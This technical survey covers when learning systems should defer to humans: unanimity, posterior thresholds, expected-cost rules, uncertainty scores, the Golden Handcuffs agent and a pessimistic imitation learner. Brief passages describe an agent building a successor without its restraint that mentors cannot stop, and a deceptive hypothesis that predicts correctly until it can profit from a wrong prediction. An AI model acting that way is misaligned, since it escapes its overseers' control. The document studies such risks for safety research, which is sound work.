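Suppose the robot may cross any slope below some limit, and its prior for the limit is uniform between 0 and 30 degrees. The staff have approved crossing at 10 degrees and refused it at 14. The limit is now equally likely to be anywhere between 10 and 14 degrees. Under unanimity, the robot defers on every slope in this range.

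At 11 degrees, three quarters of the posterior supports crossing, because three quarters of the range lies above 11. Support reaches 99% only within 0.04 degrees of either end of the range, so with δ = 0.01 the robot still defers on every slope between 10.04 and 13.96 degrees. Its deferral region shrinks from 4 degrees to 3.92. In general, a threshold removes a share δ at each end of the range and leaves 1 − 2δ of it, so even a tolerance of 10% would leave 80%.

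If 10,000 robots in this position each meet one new slope at random between 10 and 14 degrees, and the prior is right, the 1% tolerance avoids only about 200 deferrals and causes one error on average. Errors are rare because one occurs only if the slope falls near an end of the range and the true limit lies between the slope and that end. The probability of both is δ², or 1 in 10,000.

For the 1,024 strings of the singleton class, the same tolerance saves far more deferrals, because only one hypothesis labels any given string positive. If the learner sees the correct answer every time, it can act on 925 negative strings in a row before the share of hypotheses that label the next string positive exceeds 1%. It then defers at most 98 times, compared with 1,023 under unanimity. A threshold saves the most when disagreements are lopsided, which they rarely are with a cut-off on a line and random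 slopes.

The structure of the hypotheses can also allow a better rule than either criterion. Sayedi and colleagues consider rules of the form "yes if at least one of certain conditions holds". Suppose an alarm should sound when any of certain sensors is on, but the learner does not know which of its 20 sensors matter. There are about a million possible rules. The learner sorts sensors into relevant, irrelevant and undecided:

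- If a relevant sensor is on, it sounds the alarm.
- If only irrelevant sensors are on, it stays silent.
- If exactly one undecided sensor is on and no relevant one is, it defers. The answer settles that sensor.
- If two or more undecided sensors are on and no relevant one is, it sounds the alarm. If this is a mistake, all those sensors are irrelevant.

Each deferral settles one sensor and each mistake settles at least two, so a learner that makes M mistakes can defer at most 20 − 2M times. All of its mistakes are false alarms. A threshold that depends only on the hypotheses' weights does not distinguish false alarms from missed alarms.

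Cut-offs are easy to learn from random slopes but are among the hardest hypotheses to learn when an adversary chooses the slopes. Zhang and Chaudhuri show that, with a finite set of cut-offs, the adversary can force even the best deterministic learner to reach their limit. If the cut-off can take any value in a range, there is no limit, because the adversary can always pick another slope inside the disputed range.

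The formulas based on w* give no bound here either, because an even prior over a continuous range gives each exact value a weight of zero. They do give one if the robot never meets a slope within 0.015 degrees of the true limit. All limits inside that 0.03-degree gap then give the same answers, so no answer eliminates any of them. Together they hold a thousandth of the prior, which can replace w* in the formulas. With δ = 0.01, the robot defers at most 687 times and makes at most one revealed error.

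Sayedi and colleagues apply this idea to linear classifiers, using the volume of the surviving classifiers as their weight. Their learner ignores a minority whose share of the volume is at most R^(−1/k), where R is the starting volume divided by the smallest volume that can remain. It then makes at most k mistakes, and its deferrals grow at most in proportion to R^(1/k) ln R. Computing the volumes exactly is too slow, so the learner samples surviving classifiers at random and counts their votes.

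### When an adversary supplies some of the inputs

An adversary who controls every input can defeat any learner of cut-offs, but many systems face mostly ordinary inputs with some hostile or strange ones mixed in. Goel and colleagues modeled this in 2023. Clean inputs come at random from a fixed distribution, and an adversary can insert any number of others. The labels are always correct, but the learner isn't told which inputs are clean. Every mistake counts against the learner, while an abstention counts only if the input was clean.

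The results depend on the VC dimension, d, which is the largest number of situations for which the hypotheses can produce every possible combination of answers. Cut-offs have d = 1, because no cut-off allows a steep slope while forbidding a gentler one.

*Tight Mistake-Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections* (Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) gives an algorithm for a learner that knows the distribution of clean inputs. The algorithm makes at most d ln(1 + β)/ln(4/3) mistakes over T inputs, and its expected number of abstentions on clean inputs is at most 2T/β, where the designer chooses β. For a million inputs, d = 1 and β = 1,000,000, the limits are 48 mistakes and two expected abstentions on clean inputs, however many inputs the adversary inserts. Goel and colleagues' earlier algorithm had a limit on mistakes that grew with d² instead of d.

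The proof resembles the argument about W. The algorithm computes a score for the version space that starts at no more than (1 + β)ᵈ and never falls below 1. It abstains if the score would stay above three quarters of its current value whichever answer is correct. Otherwise, it gives the answer that would leave the higher score, so a mistake always cuts the score by at least a quarter.

For cut-offs, the score is 1 + βp, where p is the probability that a clean input falls in the disagreement region. With β = 1,000,000, the learner can abstain only once p is below one in a million. Until then, it gives the answer that, if correct, would leave the larger disagreement region, so each mistake at least halves p. After 20 mistakes, p is below one in a million. The score therefore measures how much the surviving hypotheses disagree about clean inputs, whereas a posterior threshold uses the hypotheses'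 prior weights.

A learner that does not know the clean distribution must err or abstain much more often. Edelman and Goel (2026), in *Reliable Abstention under Adversarial Injections*, prove that for some sets of hypotheses with d = 1, the total number of mistakes and abstentions must be at least on the order of √T. Their example is a tree in which one hidden path from the root is positive and everything else is negative.

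With a million inputs, the adversary divides them into about 1,000 blocks of 1,000. Each block shows the branches at one point on the path, and exactly one of about 1,000 branches is positive. One block, chosen at random, contains the clean inputs and looks like the others. Until the positive branch appears, answering "negative" has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong, and abstaining has the same chance of falling on a clean input. Either way, the learner loses about a thousandth of a point per input, or on the order of 1,000 points in total. A learner that knew the clean distribution could recognise the clean block and abstain on the rest without penalty.

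*Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions* (Yu and Blanchard, 2026) gives the first algorithm for this case that works for every set of hypotheses with a finite VC dimension, assuming that the adversary fixes its inputs in advance. For a chosen α between 0 and 1/3, the algorithm makes about T^(3α) mistakes and T^(1−α) clean abstentions over T inputs, ignoring factors that depend on the VC dimension and ln T. At the balanced setting, α = 1/4, both are on the order of 32,000 in a million inputs.

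Blanchard and colleagues improved this to the order of T^α mistakes and dT^(1−α) clean abstentions, and proved that no learner can do better by more than a constant factor. At α = 1/2 and d = 1, both are on the order of 1,000 for a million inputs. With the constants included, their explicit limit at this balanced setting is 6,904 mistakes. Their algorithm checks whether the answers to all inputs outside a group of past inputs would still allow every combination of answers within the group. This check replaces the unknown probabilities, which the adversary could distort by inserting many copies of the same input.

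If the adversary can react to the learner, Blanchard and colleagues obtain nearly the same rates for some sets of hypotheses, including linear classifiers. It is not yet known whether this is possible for every set with finite VC dimension. Their algorithms would also typically need computing time that grows exponentially with d.

Montasser (2026), in *Agnostic Online Learning with Reliable Abstention*, lets the adversary choose labels freely, so they may fit no hypothesis, and compares the learner's mistakes with those of the best hypothesis in hindsight. For linear classifiers and some neural networks, the learner can keep both its extra mistakes and its clean abstentions to about T^(2/3) over T inputs, or roughly 10,000 in a million. That is ten times the figure for labels that fit a hypothesis, again ignoring other factors.

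In all of this work on adversarial inputs, the learner sees the correct label after a mistake. Blanchard and colleagues give the example of a processor that predicts which way a program will branch and starts work early. The program evaluates the condition anyway, which soon shows whether the prediction was correct. Both Blanchard and colleagues and Montasser also cover a version in which the learner sees the label only if it makes a prediction. A system that defers to a human usually gets an answer only when it defers, not when it acts, so these guarantees do not carry over to it unless someone checks its actions.

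## Should a small dissenting minority matter more when the stakes are high?

A small dissenting minority should matter more when the stakes are high, if the designer can estimate how much worse a wrong action is than a deferral. A system that minimizes expected loss defers when the dissenting share of the posterior exceeds the loss from a deferral divided by the loss from an error. The standard Bayesian measure of disagreement leaves out these losses, so a dissenting hypothesis with 1% of the posterior gets the same score whether it predicts minor damage or a disaster.

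### The expected-cost rule

Suppose a wrong action costs C, a deferral costs c, and a correct action costs nothing. Let s be the posterior weight of the hypotheses that disagree with the best-supported action. Taking that action has an expected cost of sC, and deferring costs c. The system should therefore defer when

sC > c, or equivalently s > c/C.

This is a posterior threshold with δ = c/C. It is also Chow's rule, except that the cost of an error is not fixed at 1. *ECUAS_n* (Estienne, Ernst and colleagues, 2026) gives the general version, which finds the action with the lowest expected cost and rejects it if that cost is higher than the cost of rejecting.

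As errors become worse relative to questions, δ shrinks and the posterior-weighted rule approaches unanimity. The two rules coincide once δ is below m, the smallest posterior weight of any hypothesis in the version space, which happens when C exceeds c/m. For the hospital robot, m is 0.01, so they coincide when an error is more than 100 times as bad as a question. With infinitely many hypotheses, any given disagreement still leads to a deferral once C/c is large enough, but no finite ratio guarantees deferral for every disagreement.

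In case B, the hypothesis that the robot should go around the oxygen hose has a posterior probability of 0.01. If asking staff takes a minute of their time, the robot should cross the hose when the worst outcome is a scuffed hose that takes half an hour to replace, but ask when a patient could lose oxygen.

A fixed threshold ignores how bad each mistake would be, as the lawn in case C shows. Suppose that wrongly crossing the lawn is as bad as asking 5 questions, and crushing the hose is as bad as asking 100,000. The expected loss from crossing is 0.15 × 5 = 0.75 questions at the lawn and 0.01 × 100,000 = 1,000 questions at the hose. Since asking takes one question, the robot should cross the lawn and ask about the hose, but under the 95% threshold it does the reverse. No single δ produces the right behavior in both cases, because a tolerance that permits 15% dissent at the lawn also permits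 1% at the hose.

The robot could also take the long way round without asking. If a needless detour is half as bad as asking a question, going round the hose has an expected loss of 0.99 × 0.5 = 0.495 questions, compared with 1 for asking. The robot would then follow a hypothesis that is 99% likely to be false. This is safe, but the robot learns nothing from it, so it makes the same detour at the next hose. By the third hose, the expected loss from detours is about 1.5 questions, so it would have been better to ask at the start.

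The rule treats each decision separately, although an answer also helps with later ones. If the robot will meet N hoses and nobody reports damage, crossing them all has an expected loss of NsC, while a single question covers all of them. The robot should then ask when s > c/(NC). With 100 hoses, the share of dissent that justifies a question is 100 times smaller than with one.

A system that learns by acting has the opposite incentive. *Online Learning with Abstentions* (Cortes, DeSalvo and colleagues, 2017) studies a learner that incurs a fixed loss c when it abstains and sees the correct label only when it predicts. For example, a voice assistant that replies "I don't understand" gets no feedback on whether its best guess was right. The paper's algorithm chooses among K experts, each a predictor paired with a rule for abstaining. If an error has a loss of 1, the algorithm's expected total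 loss over T rounds exceeds that of the best expert by at most √(2(c² + 1)T ln K). With a million rounds, 100 experts and c = 0.1, this bound is about 3,050, the loss from that many errors.

### Mutual information leaves out the stakes

Many systems do not estimate costs. They compute an uncertainty score and defer when it passes a cut-off. The standard score for disagreement between hypotheses is the mutual information between the prediction and the hypothesis:

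I = H(average prediction) − average of H(each hypothesis's prediction).

H is Shannon entropy, −Σ p log₂ p, measured in bits. The first term is the total uncertainty about the outcome. The second is the uncertainty that would remain, on average, if someone revealed the true hypothesis. Researchers call the difference epistemic uncertainty, meaning uncertainty from lack of knowledge rather than from chance. *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning* (2011) uses this difference to choose which example a human should label next. It picks the one on which the hypotheses disagree most, so the method is called Bayesian Active Learning by Disagreement (BALD).

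A deterministic hypothesis is never unsure of its own prediction, so the second term is zero and the score equals the entropy of the vote shares. In case B, that is

−0.99 log₂ 0.99 − 0.01 log₂ 0.01 = 0.081 bits.

Neither C nor c appears in this formula. The lawn scores 0.610 bits, so any cut-off that lets the robot cross the lawn also lets it crush the hose.

When there are two possible actions, the score rises with the size of the minority, so a cut-off on the score is equivalent to a posterior threshold. A tolerance of 5% corresponds to a cut-off of 0.286 bits. With more actions, a smaller minority can produce a higher score. If 92% of the posterior supports one action and eight hypotheses with 1% each support eight others, the score is 0.642 bits. This is higher than the lawn's score, although the dissent is 8% rather than 15%. The score is higher because the dissenters disagree among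 themselves, which doesn't affect how likely the majority is to be wrong.

Mutual information distinguishes between two cases in which the posterior average probability of harm is 1%. It is zero if every hypothesis gives harm a 1% chance, and 0.081 bits if one hypothesis with weight 0.01 predicts that harm is certain and the others predict no harm.

In *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty*, Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026) explain that mutual information is the expected regret under log loss. Regret is the extra loss a system suffers because it does not know the true hypothesis, and log loss penalizes a forecast according to the probability it gave to the actual outcome. If a fixed cost C for a wrong action replaces log loss, the expected regret for deterministic hypotheses becomes sC. Mutual information and the expected-cost rule therefore use the same calculation with different losses.

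This suggests starting from the loss that matters. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024; ICML 2025) argues that a decision and its loss function determine the right measure of uncertainty. Squared error leads to variance and log loss leads to entropy, so two people with different losses may need different measures for the same forecast. Estienne and colleagues similarly warn that decisions may be suboptimal if the score does not match the user's loss function.

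The choice also matters in practice. Paplhám and colleagues compared fourteen methods on datasets in which several people had labelled each item. They ranked the methods on identifying regret, detecting inputs from outside the training distribution, and choosing examples to label. Some methods ranked near the top on one task and near the bottom on another.

### Other criticisms and alternative scores

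Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, argue that mutual information measures conflict rather than ignorance. If a learner knows nothing about the probability of an event and treats every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely, the mutual information is only 0.28 bits. If the learner has narrowed the possibilities to "always" and "never", it is 1 bit, the maximum, although the learner knows more. Wimmer and colleagues also shrank test images to about 3 × 3 pixels. For most of the models they tried, mutual information stayed very low even as accuracy collapsed, so a system that used it to decide when to defer would have continued to act.

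Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, challenges the common definition of epistemic uncertainty as the part that more data would remove. In Young's example, all the training data come from one region, but the answer to the question depends on a hidden fact that affects only another region. The mutual information stays at its maximum of one bit however much training data is added, but a single observation from the other region reduces it to zero. Similarly, the robot would learn nothing about hoses from another thousand deliveries over clear paths, but one answer would be enough. This counts in favor of deferral, because asking can get an answer that more of the same data would not provide.

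Young's second result is more worrying for systems that estimate mutual information from an ensemble, a group of separately trained networks. Networks trained across many tasks can all learn the same averaged prediction, so their disagreement falls to zero while real uncertainty remains. Those trained on a single dataset, by contrast, may disagree mainly because they started from different random values. In one of Young's experiments, the ensemble's score fell by three orders of magnitude while the true uncertainty stayed flat.

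Two further criticisms concern the use of BALD to choose training examples. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* shows that the score can be a poor estimate of how much a model's uncertainty will fall in the long run, even in very simple models with exact Bayesian updating. *Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning* (2023) points out that BALD targets uncertainty about a model's parameters without considering which inputs the model will handle. This second criticism matters less for deferral, where the input is already known.

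Some alternatives respond more strongly to rare dissent. *Subjective Risk Decomposition* (2026) discusses reverse mutual information, which measures how far the average prediction is from each hypothesis's prediction, rather than the other way round. A deterministic hypothesis gives zero probability to every action except the one it predicts, and the penalty is infinite if the average gives any of those other actions a positive probability. With deterministic hypotheses, the score is therefore infinite whenever there is any disagreement, so a cut-off on it amounts to requiring unanimity. The score still does not take into account how serious the possible harm is.

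*Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) comes closer to doing so by splitting mutual information into contributions from each possible outcome. The method gives more weight to variation in an outcome's probability when its average probability is low. In case B, "harm" would get 99 times the weight of "no harm". The designer can also mark outcomes as critical and use a score that rises when any one of them is uncertain. This accounts for which outcomes are serious, but not for how much worse one is than another.

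### An agent that expects the worst from novelty

*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) builds the stakes into the agent's hypotheses. The agent is a reinforcement learner, which receives a reward after each action and tries to collect as much reward as it can. Real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's hypotheses include environments where the reward can drop to −L. After a long run of good rewards, the agent has little to gain from trying something new and a lot to lose.

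At each step, the agent averages over its posterior to predict the value of its best plan, on a scale where receiving a reward of 1 forever has value 1 and receiving −L forever has value −L. If the predicted value is −1 or lower, the agent hands control to a mentor, which can be a human or a trusted AI system. It also hands over control at random times, less and less often, to learn from strategies it would not have tried.

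Consider a simplified case in which every hypothesis predicts a reward of either 1 forever or −L forever. If the −L hypotheses hold a share q of the posterior, the value is

(1 − q) × 1 + q × (−L) = 1 − (L + 1)q.

This reaches −1 when q = 2/(L + 1), which is 1% for L = 199. The expected-cost rule gives the same result with C = L + 1, the difference between the best and worst values, and c = 2, the difference between the best value and the trigger.

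If crushing the hose meant a reward of −199 forever, an agent in the robot's position would hand over in case B. If a wrong crossing of the lawn meant a reward of 0 forever, the value of crossing would be 0.85, and the agent would go ahead despite 15% dissent.

The agent doesn't need to be given a list of dangers, because its prior covers every environment that a computer program can simulate. Each extra bit of program length halves the weight. Past rewards have ruled out the programs that predicted −L too early. But for any event that has never happened, some programs fit all the data so far and predict −L from the moment the event occurs. These programs carry more weight when the event is simpler to describe. For example, if the robot has never left the hospital grounds, "−L forever after leaving the grounds" fits its whole history and takes little code to write.

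Let K be the length in bits of the shortest program that can recognize a given event, and let k be a fixed constant. The safety theorem shows that if L is at least 2^(K + k), the agent's own planning never causes the event until a mentor has done so. So if the mentors would never cause a certain catastrophe, the agent will not cause it either. The protection weakens each time an event happens, and after enough occurrences the agent may cause the event itself.

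The capability theorem assumes realizability and that real rewards are never negative. Under these conditions, the agent does about as well as the best mentor or better, except on a share of steps that shrinks towards zero. Over T steps, the number of exceptions grows more slowly than T^(2/3 + ε) for any positive ε. Ebtekar and Cohen also show that the expected number of handovers caused by low value is at most

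L/(1 − γ) × ln(1/w*),

where γ is the discount factor, which sets how much future rewards count. With L = 199, γ = 0.99 and w* = 10⁻⁶, the limit is about 275,000 steps, compared with 1,374 deferrals for a 1% posterior threshold. Most of the difference comes from the discount factor, because the value depends on rewards about 100 steps ahead.

The random handovers take up far more time at first. With the theorem's schedule and γ = 0.99, a handover has a 1% chance of starting at step one million and lasts about 230 steps, so mentors are in control about 70% of the time. By step one trillion, their share has fallen to about 4%.

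Strong safety also requires an enormous L. For an event that takes 100 bits to describe, L must be at least 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, even without the constant. In the simplified case, the agent would then defer to hypotheses with about 10⁻³⁰ of the posterior, which in practice amounts to requiring unanimity. The limit on handovers grows in proportion to L, so it would be too large to be useful.

Ebtekar and Cohen acknowledge other limitations. No computer can run the agent exactly. The agent treats good and bad novelty alike, so it may be unable to achieve anything its mentors could not. It might also build a successor that lacks its restraint, which a mentor might be unable to stop.

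### Deferral with an approximate predictor

Any real version of this agent would replace the ideal predictor with a learned one. Suwandi (2026), in *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction*, a paper from October 2026, works out when the deferral decision would stay the same, in a simplified setting with a fixed number of steps. Let b be the most that the two predictors' probabilities for any event can differ, under any plan the agent considers. Since returns range from −L to 1, the predicted values can differ by at most (L + 1)b. The two versions are certain to make the same decision if the ideal value is further from the trigger than

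(L + 1)b + ζ,

where ζ is the error from imperfect planning. To make sure that the learned version never misses a deferral that the ideal one would make, the designer can raise the trigger by (L + 1)b.

With L = 199 and b = 0.001, the trigger rises from −1 to −0.8. In the simplified case, the agent then defers at a share of 0.9% instead of 1%. With b = 0.01, the trigger rises to 1, the highest possible value, so the agent always defers. The safeguard is useful only if b is smaller than 2/(L + 1), which is also the share of the posterior at which the agent defers before the trigger is raised. An agent that responds to smaller minorities therefore needs a more accurate predictor.

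That accuracy is hardest to guarantee in unusual situations. Suwandi measures error by how much worse the learned predictor does on log loss over a whole training episode. If a situation arises in only one episode in 1,000, the error from that point on can be up to 1,000 times the average, because the average also includes the 999 episodes where the situation doesn't arise.

Suwandi also shows that two planners can make the same deferral decisions and still differ in safety. Suppose there are two equally likely tasks. In the first, action A earns 1 and action B earns 0, and in the second, the rewards are reversed. The ideal planner is indifferent and picks A by a tie-breaking rule. A learned predictor with a tiny error rates B slightly higher, so its planner picks B. Both actions have an expected value of about 0.5, so with a trigger of 0 neither planner defers. In the first task, the ideal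 planner always succeeds and the learned one always fails. A posterior threshold would have required deferral because the hypotheses are split evenly.

### When an improbable hypothesis predicts enormous harm

Mutual information ignores the size of the harm, while the expected-cost rule can give it too much influence. Suppose a hypothesis with a posterior weight of one in a trillion predicts that crossing a path will do as much harm as asking 10¹⁵ questions. The expected cost is 1,000 questions, so the robot defers. A program needs only a few more characters to specify 10¹⁰⁰ instead of 10¹⁵, so the predicted harm can grow much faster than the prior weight shrinks. Without a limit on losses, the most extreme hypotheses dominate every decision, however improbable they are. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging, after a story in which a stranger gets someone's wallet by promising an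 enormous reward.

Deferring does not solve the problem, because another hypothesis may predict an even greater disaster if the robot defers. If losses are unbounded, both options may have infinite expected loss, so expected loss cannot rank them. Requiring unanimity avoids this because it ignores the size of the predicted harm, but it also makes the robot defer whenever a single hypothesis dissents.

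Human answers can refute such hypotheses one at a time, but an agent that avoids exploring may never gather the evidence against them. Ebtekar and Cohen cite Leike and Hutter's result that a Bayesian agent may never learn to act optimally if it believes exploring is too harmful. The random handovers to mentors address this by supplying evidence the agent would not seek itself.

A more direct reply is to bound the losses, as Golden Handcuffs does with −L. When all the other hypotheses predict a reward of 1, those that predict −L need at least 2/(L + 1) of the posterior to trigger a deferral. If the others predict 0, the minimum falls to 1/L, or about 0.5% for L = 199. But the agent then treats all outcomes at the bound as equally bad, so cutting off one patient's oxygen might count the same as cutting off a whole ward's. Small weights can also add up: a thousand hypotheses with 0.001% each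 hold 1% together.

Designers can instead leave the hypotheses unchanged and cap the ratio C/c in the decision rule. A cap of 10,000 means that δ never falls below 0.01%, whatever harm a hypothesis predicts. Capping the number of questions per day would not work as well, because a system that saves its questions for the cases with the greatest expected loss would use them up on the most extreme predictions.

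The remaining option is a minimum weight, below which the system ignores a hypothesis. A minimum of one in a million would exclude the one-in-a-trillion hypothesis regardless of the harm it predicts. But the result depends on how finely the designer divides the hypotheses. The system would ignore a warning with a weight of 1% if the designer split it into 100,000 equal variants, each with a weight of one in ten million. The designer can avoid this by applying the minimum to the combined weight of all the hypotheses that oppose an action, but that turns the rule back into a posterior threshold. Either way, the system will ignore a true warning if its weight is too low.

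## Can unanimity among only the most probable hypotheses keep the system safe?

Unanimity among only the most probable hypotheses can keep a system safe if the true hypothesis stays among them. A designer can make that very likely by setting the inclusion threshold far below w*, the true hypothesis's prior weight. But a lower threshold admits more hypotheses that may disagree, so the system defers more often. In a small simulation, a system of this kind deferred about 490 times in 32,768 steps, although the proven limit on its deferrals is too high to be informative for a run of that length.

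### Why elimination fails for probabilistic hypotheses

Suppose the hospital staff sometimes send the robot across wet grass and sometimes send it the long way round. One hypothesis is that they send it across two thirds of the time, and another is that they do so one third of the time. If they send it across seven times and round three times, the data are 16 times as likely under the first hypothesis as under the second. The second would still remain possible after any number of observations, because an observation rules out a hypothesis only if it has a probability of zero under that hypothesis.

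The enumeration algorithm's limit of |H| − 1 deferrals no longer holds, because it relies on each answer removing at least one hypothesis, and here an answer may remove none. Under full unanimity, any hypothesis could then force deferral indefinitely, however badly it had predicted. The designer therefore needs some form of weighting to decide when a hypothesis is too improbable to count.

### An imitator that uses the lowest probability

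Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, use the posterior for this purpose. Their learner imitates a demonstrator, such as a person doing a job. Each hypothesis is a model of the demonstrator that assigns a probability to every action, given everything that has happened so far. Earlier theory of imitation learning assumed that the environment restarts after each attempt. This learner has to work without restarts, so mistakes can have lasting effects, as when a sales representative's bad email ends a relationship with a client.

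At each step, the imitator does the following:

1. It ranks the hypotheses by posterior weight.
2. It puts a hypothesis in the top set if its posterior is at least α times the summed posterior of all the hypotheses at least as probable, including itself.
3. It gives each action the lowest probability that any hypothesis in the top set gives it.
4. These probabilities usually add up to less than one. It defers with the remaining probability, and uses the demonstrator's action to update the posterior.

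When the imitator acts alone, the posterior stays the same, because its own choice is not evidence about the demonstrator.

The table shows three hypotheses about wet grass. The third column is the ratio that the imitator compares with α.

| Hypothesis | Posterior | Posterior ÷ sum down to this row | Probability of "cross" | Probability of "go round" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
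| B | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| C | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

With α = 0.2, the top set contains A and B. The imitator crosses with probability 0.7, goes round with probability 0.1 and defers with probability 0.2. With α = 0.05, C joins the set, the probability of crossing falls to 0.2, and the probability of deferring rises to 0.7.

The ratio can only fall from one row to the next, so the top set always consists of the highest-ranked hypotheses, with none skipped, and contains at most 1/α of them. If all the hypotheses are deterministic, every probability is 0 or 1, and the imitator acts only when all hypotheses in the top set predict the same action. If α is also no larger than the smallest posterior weight in the version space, the top set includes every surviving hypothesis and the rule becomes full unanimity.

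If the true hypothesis is in the top set, taking the lowest probability ensures that the imitator is never more likely to choose an action on its own than the demonstrator would be. It therefore never chooses an action that the demonstrator would never take. A posterior average does not ensure this. In the table, the average probability of going round is 0.23, more than twice the correct figure if A is true.

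### Why the truth probably stays in the top set

The guarantee depends on how the posterior of the true hypothesis moves. Let w be its current value, p(a) the probability that the demonstrator takes action a, and q(a) the posterior average of all the hypotheses' probabilities for a. When the demonstrator takes a, Bayes' rule changes w to w × p(a)/q(a), so 1/w becomes q(a)/(w × p(a)). The expected value of the new inverse is

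Σ p(a) × q(a)/(w × p(a)) = (1/w) × Σ q(a) ≤ 1/w,

summing over the actions the demonstrator might take. The p(a) terms cancel, and the q(a) terms add up to at most one. The inverse posterior of the truth therefore does not rise in expectation.

For example, suppose the staff cross wet grass two thirds of the time, the only rival hypothesis is that they cross one third of the time, and each hypothesis has a posterior of 1/2. The inverse posterior of the true hypothesis is 2. It falls to 1.5 if the staff cross and rises to 3 if they go round, so its expected value is 2/3 × 1.5 + 1/3 × 3 = 2, the same as before.

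If a quantity is never negative and does not rise in expectation, the chance that it ever reaches c times its starting value is at most 1/c. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, explain this result with a bet. If the quantity reached that level more often, someone could buy a share at the start, sell once its value had risen c-fold, and profit on average, which is impossible when the value does not rise in expectation.

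The inverse posterior of the truth starts at 1/w*. For the posterior to fall to α, the inverse must reach 1/α, which is w*/α times its starting value. The chance of this ever happening is at most α/w*. A hypothesis whose posterior is above α is always in the top set, because the sum in step 2 cannot exceed one. The truth therefore stays in the top set forever with probability at least

1 − α/w*.

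With w* = 0.001 and α = 0.00001, the guarantee holds with at least 99% probability over the imitator's whole lifetime, however long it runs. For deterministic hypotheses, α = w* would be low enough, because the posterior of the truth never falls. With probabilistic hypotheses, a run of unlikely choices by the demonstrator can lower that posterior, so Cohen and colleagues suggest setting α a few orders of magnitude below w*.

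If α is above w*, the formula guarantees nothing, and the top set can easily exclude the true hypothesis. A discussion under the post *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, which announced the imitator, describes such a case. Suppose ten billion hypotheses are equally probable, and all but the true one match the demonstrator until a certain moment, when they recommend the same harmful action. With α = 10⁻⁴, the top set contains 10,000 hypotheses, and the chance that the true one is among them is one in a million. With α at or below 10⁻¹⁰, the top set contains all ten billion, and the true hypothesis blocks the action.

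### How often the imitator defers

Let θ be the probability of deferring at a given step, and |A| the number of possible actions. Cohen and colleagues prove that the expected sum of θ³ over all steps is at most

|A| × (24/w* + 12)/α³.

Because the sum of θ³ over all steps is finite, θ, the probability of deferring, must shrink towards zero, but the number of deferrals can still grow without limit. If θ were 1/√t at step t, the cubes would add up to about 2.6, yet the imitator would defer about 2,000 times in the first million steps.

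Two of the three factors of θ come from the proof's limit on the squared disagreement among the top hypotheses, which shrinks as their predictions approach the truth. The third appears because the imitator learns only when it defers. The division by α³ comes partly from the size of the set, which can contain up to 1/α hypotheses. That accounts for one factor of 1/α. A hypothesis with only an α share of the weight can also make errors 1/α times as large as those of the group's average, and squaring those errors gives the other two factors.

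This limit is far worse than the one for a posterior threshold with deterministic hypotheses, which grows only with the logarithm of 1/w*. If the designer sets α to a fixed fraction of w*, the imitator's limit grows with the fourth power of 1/w*. Cohen and colleagues call this a weakness and do not know whether a better proof could remove it.

One suggestion is to let the demonstrator take every action for a while at the start. If hypotheses holding half the posterior weight confidently predict the wrong action at each step, the true hypothesis's weight roughly doubles each time. Ten such steps would raise it from one in a million to about one in a thousand, and would cut the limit by a factor of about 10¹². The method fails if each false hypothesis is wrong at a different step, because each observation then removes only one of them.

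An imitator that rarely defers can still defer at the right moment. The concern behind the imitator is that a hypothesis might itself pursue a goal, predicting the demonstrator correctly until it could gain something from a wrong prediction. Researchers call the risk of selecting such a hypothesis the inner alignment problem. If one of these hypotheses predicts correctly for a thousand steps, the imitator may not defer at all in that time. When its prediction then differs from that of the true hypothesis, the imitator defers, provided both hypotheses are in the top set. The demonstrator's answer then counts against the false hypothesis.

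### Keeping unlikely events unlikely

Much of the earlier theory assumed a fixed limit on how bad an outcome can be. Cohen and colleagues argue that people keep the worst events very rare, so an imitator that raises an event's probability from one in a billion to 1% is more worrying than one that raises it from 1% to 2%. They therefore prove a limit on how far the imitator can raise the probability of any event.

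The argument uses the imitator's total probability of each action, whether it chooses the action itself or defers and the demonstrator chooses it. While the truth is in the top set, this total is at most 1 + θ times the demonstrator's own probability. The factors multiply from step to step, but they approach 1 as deferrals become rare. Let D be the probability that the event happens within t steps when the demonstrator takes every action. Let P be the probability that it happens under the imitator while the truth stays in the top set, and let s be the limit on the summed cubes. The proof gives

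P ≤ D × exp((t² × s/P)^(1/3)).

Solving this for P shows that P approaches zero as D does, but very slowly, roughly in proportion to 1/(ln(1/D))³. If D is exactly zero, P is zero too.

### A travel agency with 531,441 hypotheses

Cohen and colleagues tested the imitator on an invented travel agency. An employee recommends restaurants to three clients by answering four yes-or-no questions, such as whether the restaurant should have a Michelin star. For each client and question, the employee says yes with a probability of 1/3, 2/3 or 1, so there are 3¹² = 531,441 hypotheses about the 12 probabilities. Clients need recommendations at random times, on average at three eighths of the steps. A client quits once the recommendations so far are more than 100 times as likely under some other set of preferences as under the client's own. A client also quits immediately if a recommended restaurant lacks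 something they always want.

With α = 10⁻¹⁴, Cohen and colleagues ran the imitator for 32,768 steps with 20 different random seeds. It deferred 486.75 ± 52.63 times per run, and no client quit. A run of this length requires about 12,300 recommendations, so the employee had to make about 4% of them.

In one of these runs, after 1,000 steps, the most probable hypothesis gave a certain combination of answers for the second client a probability of 22%. Other hypotheses in the top set gave figures from 11% to 44%. The imitator used the lowest figure, 11%, which came from a hypothesis about four million times less probable than the leading one. Elsewhere in the same run, one rival value for a single question had fallen to a posterior of 2⁻⁷⁸, but no observation had ruled it out.

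Only one of the theorems' two bounds is useful here. With equal priors, α/w* is about 5 × 10⁻⁹, so the chance that the truth ever leaves the top set is at most about 1 in 188 million. With 17 possible actions, the bound on the summed cubes is about 2 × 10⁵⁰. That sum could not exceed 32,768 even if the imitator deferred at every step, so the bound doesn't help predict how often it will defer.

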